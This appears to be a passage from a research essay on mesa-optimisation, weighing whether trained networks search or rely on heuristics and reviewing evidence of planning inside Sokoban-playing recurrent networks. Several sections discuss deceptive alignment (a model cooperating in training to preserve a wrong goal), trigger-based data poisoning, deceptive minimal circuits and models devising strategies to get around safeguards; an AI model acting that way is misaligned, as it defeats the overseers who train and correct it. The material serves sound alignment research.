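Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had argued along these lines in the discussion of Barnett's first post. In his view, the argument for risk is that an AI system's capabilities might generalise without its objective generalising, and this doesn't depend on how mesa-optimisation is defined. By "objective" he means the goal that best explains the system's behaviour, however the system works internally. But he thought the definition affected which solutions people would try. Researchers who expect an explicit objective may build tools to find it in the weights, and those tools could miss a dangerous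 system that has no explicit objective.

A commenter in the same discussion described the worry at three levels of generality. In the most general version, a trained system generalises badly in some arbitrary way. In the intermediate version, the system can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal different from the one it was trained on. In the most specific version, it contains an explicit search, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. The commenter wanted people to test their solutions against the intermediate version, but thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the most specific one.

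One of the paper's co-authors basically agreed and was happy to drop the claim that optimisation is the right description of agents, but thought it worth keeping the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that selected it. Mikulik, who also worked on the paper, later wrote an overview of its ideas. In a comment listed in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, he recommended the overview partly because it "deemphasises the mechanism of optimisation".

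### How capable a controller could be

Barnett thinks a system built like the lander could cause a disaster, even though the lander itself is very simple. He imagines a system that also has a list of situations with a response to each, but whose responses are powerful subroutines such as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris". Some of these subroutines may search, but the failure comes from the outer rules, which can call the wrong subroutine for the situation. An observer who found the route-finding search and identified its objective would learn that it looks for short routes, and would find nothing wrong.

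Hubinger did not accept this as a counterexample. He saw it as optimisation with an objective that depends on the situation, which fits the 2019 framework well enough. A fixed list of cases would also be fairly easy to interpret. He was more concerned about systems whose objective changes in a feedback loop with their own optimisation, as seems to happen in humans. He still thought capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk need optimisation, though he was "pretty uncertain about that".

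Barnett replied with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We can write down a function that this person maximises, but the function only repeats the instructions. I think Barnett is right about the description, but Hubinger's point about capability still holds, because the capable parts of Barnett's imagined system are the ones that may search.

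Another commenter, writing about Botvinick's result, doubted that the distinction limits capability at all. Well-tuned linear estimates give good approximate answers to many problems that calculus solves exactly, so a system that can't do calculus may still give good answers. Similarly, it might be possible to build a good approximation to search out of parts that only control. The commenter gave no example.

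Demski came to a similar view in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, where he lists the ways a system can arrive at a strategy, from the most search-like to the least:

1. It tries out a large space of strategies by brute force.
2. It combines brute force with heuristics that save steps.
3. It uses a method such as binary search or Newton's method, which still steps through possibilities but exploits the structure of the problem.
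4. It calculates the answer directly, as calculus often allows.
5. It applies a decision tree, which involves a little computation and generalises to some new cases.
6. It looks the answer up in a table.

He declines to draw a line anywhere in this list. He argues that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they will be easier to guard against, but they will still be part of the problem.

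He also considers the objection that a network has no reason to memorise effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. He answers that realistic controllers won't be lookup tables. Training will compress their strategies into simpler rules, and a simple rule that works on the training examples can generalise in the wrong direction, as the lander's rule about red ground does. Demski's argument about equal effectiveness is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether controllers as effective as the best searchers exist, which is what he and Hubinger disagree about.

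### Retargeting the search

If dangerous models do search, developers might be able to use that to control them. Hubinger made a general remark to this effect in reply to Barnett, saying that it could help researchers to factor models into pieces. Wentworth turned the idea into a specific proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which people were still citing in 2025 and 2026. He assumes that a capable AI system will form an internal concept of something worth aiming it at, such as what its user intends. He also assumes that it will develop a general-purpose search process that accepts different goals. Developers with good enough tools for reading networks would then do three things:

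1. Find the concept.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that the concept is its goal.

This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because the developers would set the mesa-objective directly, but they would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth expects they would need to write the target in the system's own internal concepts, which may be easier for "user intention" than for "human values". They would probably also have to repeat the rewiring during training, while the search was only partly formed, to stop a misaligned system from developing before they intervened. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

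Shah thought it was an interesting baseline, but expected that the systems people care about would probably not contain a search of this kind. The claim that they would is a very specific one about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it weak. He also noted that a model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might well compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in producing those plans. Replacing the goal used to rank them wouldn't necessarily change which plans the model produces.

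Stockfish, a leading chess program, combines a search with specialised heuristics for judging whether a move helps to win. A reader of Wentworth's essay imagined changing its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. The search would still run, but the heuristics would no longer speed it up, and Stockfish's tables of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, a searcher can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the goal as a rough guide, and this works for any goal in the maze. He expects a general-purpose search to include methods for generating such heuristics when it gets a new problem.

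Shah and Wentworth then found that they had been imagining different systems. Shah had pictured a model that is one large search with a single fixed goal, and he saw no reason why gradient descent would keep heuristics for that goal out of the search. Wentworth had pictured a model that repeatedly calls a search subroutine on different subproblems. Retargeting that model would require a new goal only for the outermost call, and the model could still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained model could be built this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

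They also disagreed about whether the method would work on a human brain, supposing someone could read and edit it. Wentworth thought it basically would, while Shah expected it to fail. Wentworth mentioned a colleague who, within two years, had designed a prototype office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. He argued that someone who can take on such different jobs must have a search process that accepts new goals, although he conceded that most people seldom use theirs.

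Retargeting doesn't strictly need search, since Demski's missile takes its goal as an input without searching. But retargeting Barnett's lander would require rewriting all its rules, because each one includes the preference for red. The proposal needs a goal that is stored in one place and used by the rest of the system.

Shah also preferred methods that still give some protection when tools for reading networks are poor, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Even if a debater can show only that its opponent's activations relate to making pathogens, that is useful to the judge. Retargeting can't use such partial information.

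### Which risks depend on search

A system can competently pursue a wrong goal without searching, as the lander and perhaps the CoinRun agent show. Developers can test for this without knowing how the system works, by changing the training environment and watching where the system goes.

Hubinger uses "deceptive alignment" for a model whose objective differs from the training objective, and which cares about outcomes beyond the current round of training, understands that it is being trained, and cooperates in order to preserve its objective. He assumes that such a model searches. In *Gradations*, Demski argues that it need not. A controller can store its knowledge of the goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two by calculation. Training can then raise the model's score by improving its knowledge of the world without correcting a wrong goal, and the model cooperates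 because cooperation serves that goal. On this account, deceptive alignment requires a separately represented goal. Demski thinks this may be a more practical definition of a mesa-optimiser than search, since there is little reason to expect a model without such a goal to be consistently misaligned in the same direction.

Some behaviour that looks deceptive requires even less. Attackers can poison training data so that a network behaves normally until an input contains a certain trigger, and the network needs only a stored rule to do this. Demski also cites GPT-3, which continues a misspelt text with more misspellings even though it can spell. He did not know whether GPT-3 searched, but he calls this behaviour hiding information and attributes it to training that rewarded imitation of human text.

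The risk that depends most on search is that a model will get around safeguards by devising a strategy it didn't learn in training. A controller has only the strategies it learned in training, unless it is also a mesa-learner and can acquire more while it runs. Some of its strategies may still be harmful. Demski expects controllers to pick up habits such as gathering resources, because so many effective strategies include them.

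The effectiveness of several countermeasures also depends on whether the model searches. Tools that look for a search process and read its objective will find nothing in a model that doesn't search. Demski pointed out that any technique for preventing search by limiting a network's computing power, if one were invented, would also fail on such a model. A controller like his missile uses very little computation to choose what to do, so the limit could leave it unchanged.

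## Whether training favours search or stored heuristics

The risks from search matter more if training often produces networks that search. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of their 2019 paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues consider how this depends on the task and the training method. Some tasks don't need search, such as tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough to play perfectly and training can produce those rules instead. For harder tasks, Hubinger and colleagues give two arguments that training favours search, one based on the variety of the task and the other on how long a description good behaviour needs.

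### Tasks that keep changing

Guaranteeing a certain level of performance requires ruling out the policies that fall short of it. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining policies. Training can rule out policies in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do so at run time by searching for a good action in its current situation. Training has to cover every situation that might come up, while a run-time search deals only with the current one.

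They turn this into a small model. Suppose the environment has $N$ kinds of instance, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can apply $P$ bits in total. It costs training $f(x)$ bits to produce a network that can apply $x$ bits of its own to each instance. The remaining bits go into tuning, which all $N$ instances have to share. Each instance therefore gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

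Training does best with the $x$ that maximizes this total. For example, suppose $P$ is 1,000 and training must use 10 bits for each bit of run-time search, so $x$ can be at most 100. With 5 kinds of instance, a network that doesn't search gets 1,000/5 = 200 bits per instance, while one whose training goes entirely into search gets 100. With 100 kinds, the network that doesn't search gets only 10 bits per instance, and the one that searches still gets 100. The two are equal at 10 kinds. The number of bits needed to build the search doesn't rise with $N$, because the same procedure works on every instance.

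Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the model by contrasting plants with humans. Evolution has to tune plants for a very wide range of conditions, so their behaviour stays simple, while humans can work out what to do even in places unlike any their ancestors lived in.

They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every instance needs a completely different policy. If the same five rules solve all 100 kinds of maze, tuning is divided among five cases instead of 100, and the network without search again does better in the example above. They concede in a footnote that $N$ depends on how finely one divides up the environment. The argument therefore applies to tasks with few shortcuts that carry over from one instance to the next, and it doesn't show how many real tasks are like that.

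Hubinger and colleagues also thought that heuristics suited many systems of the time better than search, because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. Their exceptions were Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs used a hand-coded tree search. They guessed that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in tree search would have to learn something similar.

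A reader of the paper made the opposite bet, that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance. Another reader replied with a game that has no shortcuts. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string. Each turn, the player adds either A or B, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit of the string is 1. Without computing the hash, a player wins about half the time, whatever rule they follow. A player who can compute it can test sequences of ten letters before playing until one wins. About half of the 1,024 sequences win, so this takes about two tries on average. The first reader answered that the claim was about "realistic" tasks, but didn't yet know how to define them.

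In the same discussion, a parent described a child learning logic puzzles. At the start of a new game, the child used a lot of trial and error and backtracked whenever she got stuck. After a while she recognised solutions earlier, sometimes as soon as she saw the puzzle. When the levels became harder or changed in kind, she returned to trial and error. This fits the model quite well, since she searched when puzzles were unfamiliar and stopped when they began to resemble each other.

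### Short descriptions

The other argument applies even if training contains only one maze. Suppose the route through it has 10,000 left-or-right choices. A network needs 10,000 bits to store that route. A program that finds a path through any maze might take 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, and it stays the same length for a longer maze. If training favours short descriptions, it may produce the general program even when the network only has to solve one maze. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe a mesa-optimiser as a highly compressed version of the policy it ends up following.

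The argument depends on training being biased towards simplicity, and this bias could have three sources. Developers sometimes penalise large weights or make different parts of a network share weights. Neural networks also seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones, even without such a penalty. Finally, a network of limited size has to use its capacity efficiently to perform well. None of these supports the argument if the task has no pattern to exploit, as when a classifier has to learn random noise.

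Wentworth supports the argument by counting settings of the weights. A policy that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it. If each weight were a switch with two positions, a policy that fixed 20 switches would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many settings as one that fixed 30. Training that starts from a random setting would then be more likely to find the policy that needs fewer weights. Wentworth concludes that we can probably rule out a network made of many separate rules, each triggered by its own situation, because a search with a simple objective is much more compact.

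*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* lists other influences on whether a network learns to search. A network that has to predict people may learn to reason about their goals and plans, and can then use the same reasoning for its own. Memory makes search easier, because the network can save intermediate results and continue later. Developers can reduce the pressure towards search by writing a search algorithm into the system, or by training many narrow systems instead of a general one. A penalty on running time should also reduce it, because the penalty favours working out heuristics during training over searching at run time.

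### The cost of running a search

The main argument against search rests on running time. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, points out that the usual measure of a program's simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that does the job, however long it takes to run. His example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ shuffles on average to sort ten items. A slightly longer program that inserts each item in its place needs at most 45 comparisons.

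Human programmers like short programs because their time usually costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov thinks this is why they expect search everywhere. Gradient descent instead has to arrange a fixed amount of computation, which he puts at up to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A search has to fit within these limits, and any computation or memory it uses is unavailable for better heuristics. If predicting the result of one move took the network ten steps, it could look at most five moves ahead, even if it considered many moves in parallel.

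He allows that search may be favoured in some cases. Randomised mazes have few regularities to exploit, so search is at little disadvantage there, and a bias towards simplicity could tip training towards it. Evolution may also have favoured search more than gradient descent does, because it had to fit the instructions for a brain into DNA. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same point about DNA and agreed that deep learning, which sets each weight directly, has no such bottleneck. This difference weakens the analogy between humans and trained networks.

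Vendrov also doubts that counting settings of the weights favours short descriptions. His example is a model that is just a square matrix of numbers. Some matrices merge different inputs into the same output, and each of these simple behaviours has more settings than any one complicated behaviour. But there are so many more complicated behaviours that a matrix chosen at random almost certainly has one of them. Real networks are not single matrices, so the example doesn't refute Wentworth, but it does mean that his count needs further assumptions about which behaviours exist.

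Shah's objection to search, in his exchange with Wentworth about retargeting, was also about efficiency. He argued that heuristics achieve more with the same computation and that developers will select hard for efficient models. A commenter replied that even a modest search is worth having. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve and the model can judge them accurately, the best of 100 plans is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The gain grows slowly after that, reaching only about 3.9 standard deviations for the best of 10,000. But a heuristic that made the typical plan 2.5 standard deviations better would achieve as much with one plan as the search does with 100, which supports Shah's argument. A network could also use both heuristics and search.

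Wentworth replied that Shah and Vendrov were picturing search as guess and check. The search he has in mind produces its own heuristics by first solving an easier problem, such as finding a path through a maze while ignoring the walls. This method works for many problems, so a network could store it once. Wentworth also argued that a search that can call itself on smaller problems is more compact than a separate procedure for each. For example, a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same method to find a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

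This answers the charge of inefficiency well, but it relies on Wentworth's broader meaning of search, which doesn't require comparing options. Vendrov's example is Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard method that solves systems of linear equations directly. Training could favour it for exactly the reasons Wentworth gives. The compression argument therefore supports general procedures. To show that training favours a network that compares options, one must also show that the shortest general procedure for the task compares them, as it probably does for the hash game but doesn't for linear equations.

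Shah's premise about efficiency drew criticism again after OpenAI released its o-series, models that write out long reasoning before they answer. A commenter found the premise ironic in retrospect, since researchers were now excited about paying for more computation at run time, much of it used to generate attempts and discard the bad ones. Shah stood by his view, saying he had long expected early powerful systems to be expensive to run. He saw "a world of difference" between a model that does better when it thinks for longer and one with an explicit goal that developers could replace. The commenter is right that developers evidently do pay for inefficient methods that work, but this doesn't show what training produces inside the network.

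### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an agent

If excess computation allows search and hidden goals, selecting the solution that uses the least computation might prevent them. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether, in an idealised case, the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, without loops. A daemon, in Christiano's sense, is an agent that makes good predictions only because they serve its own ends. It might start making bad predictions if circumstances changed.

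He suspected it couldn't, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and the answer during training is always yes. A circuit with "yes" built in would be smaller, and it could never decide otherwise. Proving this is harder. The natural proof would be a method that takes any circuit containing a daemon and produces a smaller one without it. But if the daemon's workings were cryptographically scrambled, no efficient method could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof would have to show this without constructing it.

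Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample. Suppose we play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit to predict the opponent's moves. The opponent is an agent working against us, so a circuit that predicts it well has to reproduce its reasoning. One could object that this circuit is just the model of an adversary we asked for, so Kosoy added that the training games differ from the later ones and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent imitates another agent that looks for a strategy whose best reply is as easy as possible to exploit. The smallest circuit that predicts the opponent's moves then has to contain that agent. We win the training games but lose the later ones because we rely on the same circuit.

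Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple version of the trap. The opponent plays rock throughout training, we learn to answer with paper, and the opponent then switches to scissors in the games that matter. But the smallest circuit that reproduces the opponent's training moves only has to output "rock", so it doesn't contain an agent. Kosoy's example needs a game in which the opponent's moves are so varied that reproducing the opponent's reasoning takes fewer gates than storing its results.

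Hubinger had already published a counterexample with an explicit search in it, and mentioned it under Demski's post of August 2020. Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) uses tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". It relies on two assumptions:

1. For some set of tasks like these, the smallest circuit learns a policy from the data it receives and then runs that policy.
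2. For at least one task in the set, the policy it learns is deceptive.

He then combines the tasks into one large task that starts with any one of them. The requirement is still average performance across the set, so the same circuit is still the smallest that meets it. It now behaves deceptively on part of a single task. The circuit is small, but nothing makes it choose small policies, so even if smallness guaranteed the circuit's safety, the guarantee wouldn't extend to the policies it finds.

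Shah was not convinced, because the reasoning that rules out a daemon in the smallest circuit should also rule out a learning algorithm. If that circuit skips every unnecessary calculation, it should contain only the finished policies and a few tests to recognise which task it faces. Hubinger answered that such a circuit gets too large as tasks are added. If a learning algorithm takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 1,000, storing the policies takes fewer gates only when there are fewer than 1,000 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where he doubted that anything could beat a method like gradient descent over a large enough set of functions. Shah agreed that a giant table would fail there, but still expected very good heuristics to solve such problems directly.

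Another reader noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, then there is a single combined task whose smallest circuit also has that property. Hubinger agreed, and said the story about learning was there to make the assumptions plausible. So the counterexample depends on whether learning at run time is the smallest solution, which the proof does not show.

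A later commenter on Christiano's question found Hubinger's argument "reasonably convincing", but asked whether selection for small circuits causes the problem or merely accompanies it. If it merely accompanies the problem, developers might still be able to penalize computation, as long as they can get the model to apply the same penalty to anything it learns internally. The commenter thought it "totally unclear" whether this could work.

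### Storing the answers or running the search

Kosoy asked Demski why he had originally described her example as a controller, given that the circuit simulates an opponent who presumably searches. He replied that he had imagined the smallest circuit would never search, and would do something closer to memorising the results of a search, with some abstractions to save space. Kosoy answered that a computation of $t$ steps fits into a circuit of about $t^2$ gates, which can be far smaller than a record of all its results. Demski accepted this and concluded that simulating a search and storing its results take circuits of roughly the same size if the search takes exponentially many steps. Simulation needs the smaller circuit when the search is faster than that, and memorisation does when it is slower.

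*Relations Among Complexity Measures* (Pippenger and Fischer, 1979) improved on the $t^2$ bound by showing that $T$ steps fit into a logic network with a number of gates proportional to $T \log T$. The length of the network's longest chain of gates is proportional to $T$. For a problem with a 20-bit input and a one-bit answer, a full table of answers has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ entries. An efficient search might take $20^3 = 8{,}000$ steps, while an exhaustive search of all 20-bit strings takes at least $2^{20}$. The sizes below ignore constant factors and use base-2 logarithms.

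| | Steps | Gates | Longest chain of gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient search | 8,000 | about 104,000 | about 8,000 |
| Exhaustive search, one string at a time | 1,048,576 | about 21 million | about 1 million |
| Full table | none | about 1 million | about 20 |

The efficient search takes about a tenth as many gates as the table, and the exhaustive search takes 20 times as many as the table. A small circuit would therefore run the efficient search but memorise the results of the exhaustive one. Demski's description "roughly tied" is accurate for exhaustive search only to within a factor of 20, the length of the input in bits. Kosoy's cruder bound, which allows $t^2$ gates for a search of $t$ steps, gives the wrong answer for the efficient search at this size, because $8{,}000^2$ is 64 million, more gates than the table uses. Under that bound, a search of $n^3$ steps becomes smaller than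 the table only for inputs of 30 bits or more.

Constant factors could reverse the result at 20 bits, especially since table entries can share gates. They matter much less for longer inputs. At 40 bits, the efficient search takes 64,000 steps and about a million gates, while the full table has about 1.1 trillion entries. But a network needs to store only the inputs that occur. If only 1,000 of the million possible 20-bit inputs occur, and recognising each takes about 20 gates, a partial table needs about 20,000 gates and is smaller than the efficient search. Shah made a similar point about environments without randomness, where a system can store the one path it will take and ignore all other situations.

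The last column matters because "most economical" can mean the fewest gates or the shortest running time. A lookup table is large but very fast, since it follows only one choice for each bit of the input. A penalty on running time therefore favours the table even where a penalty on gates favours search, and a penalty on description length favours search in both cases. Hubinger and Shah disagreed partly because Hubinger was counting gates when Shah brought up the speed of a giant table.

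The chain of gates is also a problem for real networks, because a network with 50 layers would have to fit 160 steps into each layer to run 8,000 dependent steps in a single forward pass. The network might do better to store answers to common cases and search only when it has no stored answer. Similarly, a chess program with limited time and memory would probably keep a database of the most common endgames and calculate the rest when they arise.

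### What gradient descent can find

Gradient descent doesn't favour the smallest circuit, because nothing in the loss rewards a solution for fitting into a smaller network. The developers choose the network's size before training, and in an ordinary network a forward pass takes the same amount of computation whether or not the weights do anything useful. According to Vendrov, gradient descent favours solutions in which the sum of the squared weights is small. Two weights of 1 have a sum of squares of 2, while a single weight of 2 has a sum of 4, so this measure favours spreading a calculation over more connections, even though that makes the circuit larger.

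Training changes the weights in small steps, each of which should reduce the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm reachable if a path of such steps leads to it with at most minor setbacks. Search may be hard to reach because a network gains nothing from generating options until it can also evaluate them, and vice versa. Heuristics don't have this problem because each new rule can improve performance by itself. However, a network could acquire the parts of a search for other reasons, for example by learning to predict what happens next, and combine them later.

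Researchers can often prove that a network could represent an algorithm without knowing whether training would find it. A two-layer network can represent any yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits, including parity (whether the number of ones is odd), but it is unclear whether gradient-based training can learn such functions efficiently without help from the network's design. The hash game has the same difficulty. Only search wins it reliably, but a network would first have to learn the hash function exactly, because an almost correct version is useless.

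Recent work on transformers leaves the same gap between what a network can compute and what training produces. It was already known that a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can, if it may write out enough intermediate steps. In earlier constructions, the number of written steps for each step of the machine grew at least in proportion to the memory the machine used. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this number considerably. The result makes it less plausible that transformers are unable to run a long search, but it concerns weights that a mathematician can specify, and training might never arrive at them.

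NicholasKees and janus wrote in 2022 that they had very little idea which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn. Still, in theory, search should be most likely in networks trained on puzzles that differ every time, where rules of thumb often fail and the available computation allows looking a few steps ahead. Randomised mazes and similar games meet these conditions, and they are small enough for researchers to examine the networks that play them.

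## Planning found inside trained networks

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a small warehouse, is one of these games. Every level is different, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. One family of Sokoban networks is the best-studied candidate for a mesa-searcher, and researchers now know roughly how these networks choose their moves. Chess networks and language models are harder to analyze, so there is less evidence about them.

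### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network represents the direction in which a box will leave a certain square. They run the network on thousands of levels, record its activations, and label each record with what happened to the box later. Then they train a probe on these records. The probe is usually linear, which means that for each possible answer $k$ it has a list of weights $w_k$ and computes a score from the activations $g$:

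$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. A linear probe can do little calculation of its own, so if it predicts well on new levels, the activations probably already contain the information in a simple form. Researchers check this by training a second probe on the raw picture of the level. If the second probe does just as well, the network's activations have added nothing.

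Accuracy is a poor measure here because boxes never cross most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Researchers instead use the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds). A probe with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%.

Because the network may not use what a probe can read, researchers also intervene on the activations. The simplest method adds the probe's own weights to the activations, which raises the score for the chosen answer. A more careful method makes the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level $\alpha$. If $h$ stands for the activations and $p$ for the probe's weights, the new activations are

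$$h' = h + p \, \frac{\max(0, \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\|p\|^2}$$

For example, take $h = (1, 1)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 32$. The score starts at 7, and adding $p$ raises it by $\|p\|^2 = 25$, so the method adds $p$ once to reach 32, giving $h' = (4, 5)$. If the network uses this information to move boxes, the box should now go the other way. The change has no effect if it is too small and makes the network behave erratically if it is too large.

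Researchers can also ablate part of a network, which means deleting information by setting activations to zero. Ablation shows that the part matters but not what it does, since damage can worsen play in many ways. Both methods therefore need controls, such as making a random change of the same size or deleting the same number of other parts.

### A network with no built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The playable area in the standard levels is eight squares by eight.

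Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on this game without giving it a model of the rules or a planning algorithm. They named the design DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The version that later researchers examined has three layers and runs them three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation.

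The network's hidden state keeps the layout of the board. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. The network updates each square's numbers from those of the square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. Information therefore mostly travels one square per layer, although a shortcut also broadcasts a summary of the whole board.

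After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of the test levels from the easiest of three sets. A large ResNet, an image-recognition design without recurrence, solved 96%. Designs with built-in planning structures did worse. One that simulates possible futures solved 84%, and one that imitates a classical planning algorithm solved 56%.

Guez and colleagues called their network a planner, but they defined planning by behaviour so that the term would include a network that had learned to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly. In their view, a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from modest amounts of data, and perform better when given more time to compute. Their network did all three. A good enough set of heuristics might too, so this evidence could not settle whether the network was a mesa-searcher.

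The most suggestive result was that the network solves more levels when given thinking time, meaning that researchers show it the first picture of a level several times before letting it move. Later work on a copy of the network put the gain at 4.7%, although one paper attributes it to six extra steps and another to ten looks at the first picture. With six steps, the network newly solved 6.87% of levels and newly failed 2.23%, a net gain of 4.64 percentage points. More than 16 steps made it slightly worse again.

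*Pacing Outside the Box*, a post from the research organisation FAR AI, described this effect as "highly suggestive of planning" and introduced the network as the clear example of a mesa-optimiser that the field had lacked. A commenter asked how to distinguish planning from the possibility that the extra steps only let the network extract more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The benefit of extra thinking time isn't enough to tell, because more computation would help in either case.

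### Plans in the hidden state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network they trained themselves. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They then trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never".

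Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read the raw board. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network stores what will happen at a square in the activations for that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In some levels the network first formed a blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compared this process to parallel bidirectional search, in which an algorithm searches from the start and the goal at the same time until the two searches meet.

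That comparison rests on looking at examples, and their interventions are firmer evidence that the network acts on the routes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the network took the short route. They edited the hidden state so that it represented "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route.

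| What the intervention changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, using the probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, using random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes also worked surprisingly often, so the controls matter. The levels were simple and handmade, and the edit had to mark the short route as "never" at every step.

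Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same idea on hard levels from the standard set. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to send a box in a specific alternative direction, the box went that way 49.3% of the time. Many of these edits would have required a push that made the level unsolvable, and the network tended not to carry them out. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. If they stopped intervening partway along a poor route, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

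The probes also show that during the extra thinking time, the represented routes get longer and match the network's later moves more closely. This partly answers the commenter's objection, since the network uses the extra computation to extend a plan. The extra time matters most in levels where the obvious first push is a mistake. In levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it put the first box in place about four steps too early without it.

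The network also learned to obtain such time for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level and returns to where it was without touching a box. Every step costs 0.1 points of reward, so at first sight this is waste. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of these cycles in one set of levels and gathered several kinds of evidence that most of them buy computation:

- Cycles mostly begin in the first five steps, when the plan is still poor. The probe's F1 score is 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable moments without one.
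- The represented plan grows by 2.03 squares per step during a cycle and by 1.37 squares otherwise.
- Six steps of forced waiting at the start remove about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers retrained the network with a cheaper "do nothing" action, it replaced many of its cycles with that action.

Pacing shows that the network's behaviour depends on how complete its plan is, but a learned rule such as "wander while no route is strong enough" would produce this without search. A probe trained to detect whether the network was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, so the network probably doesn't keep track of whether it is pacing.

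Despite all this, in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They distinguished a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They found a plan that the network used and saw it change from one route to another, but they did not find two routes present at once or any mechanism for choosing between them. They also looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The extra thinking time a level needed did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

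### How a route grows, fails and wins

Reading the network's weights answered some of these questions. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, first posted in June 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand. They found that they hardly needed probes, because single channels already represent the routes. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that, when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. They counted 20 channels for box movement, 10 for player movement and 29 that combine several directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. The other 37 hold target positions, the next move, or nothing that they could interpret.

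To see how a route forms, suppose a row of squares has a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, with nothing between them. The weights that read the picture turn on the "box right" channel at square 2, because a box is there, and at square 5, because a push from there would put a box on the target. A second set of weights then copies this activity forwards from square 2 to square 3, and a third copies it backwards from square 5 to square 4. The channel is now active at squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is a complete route.

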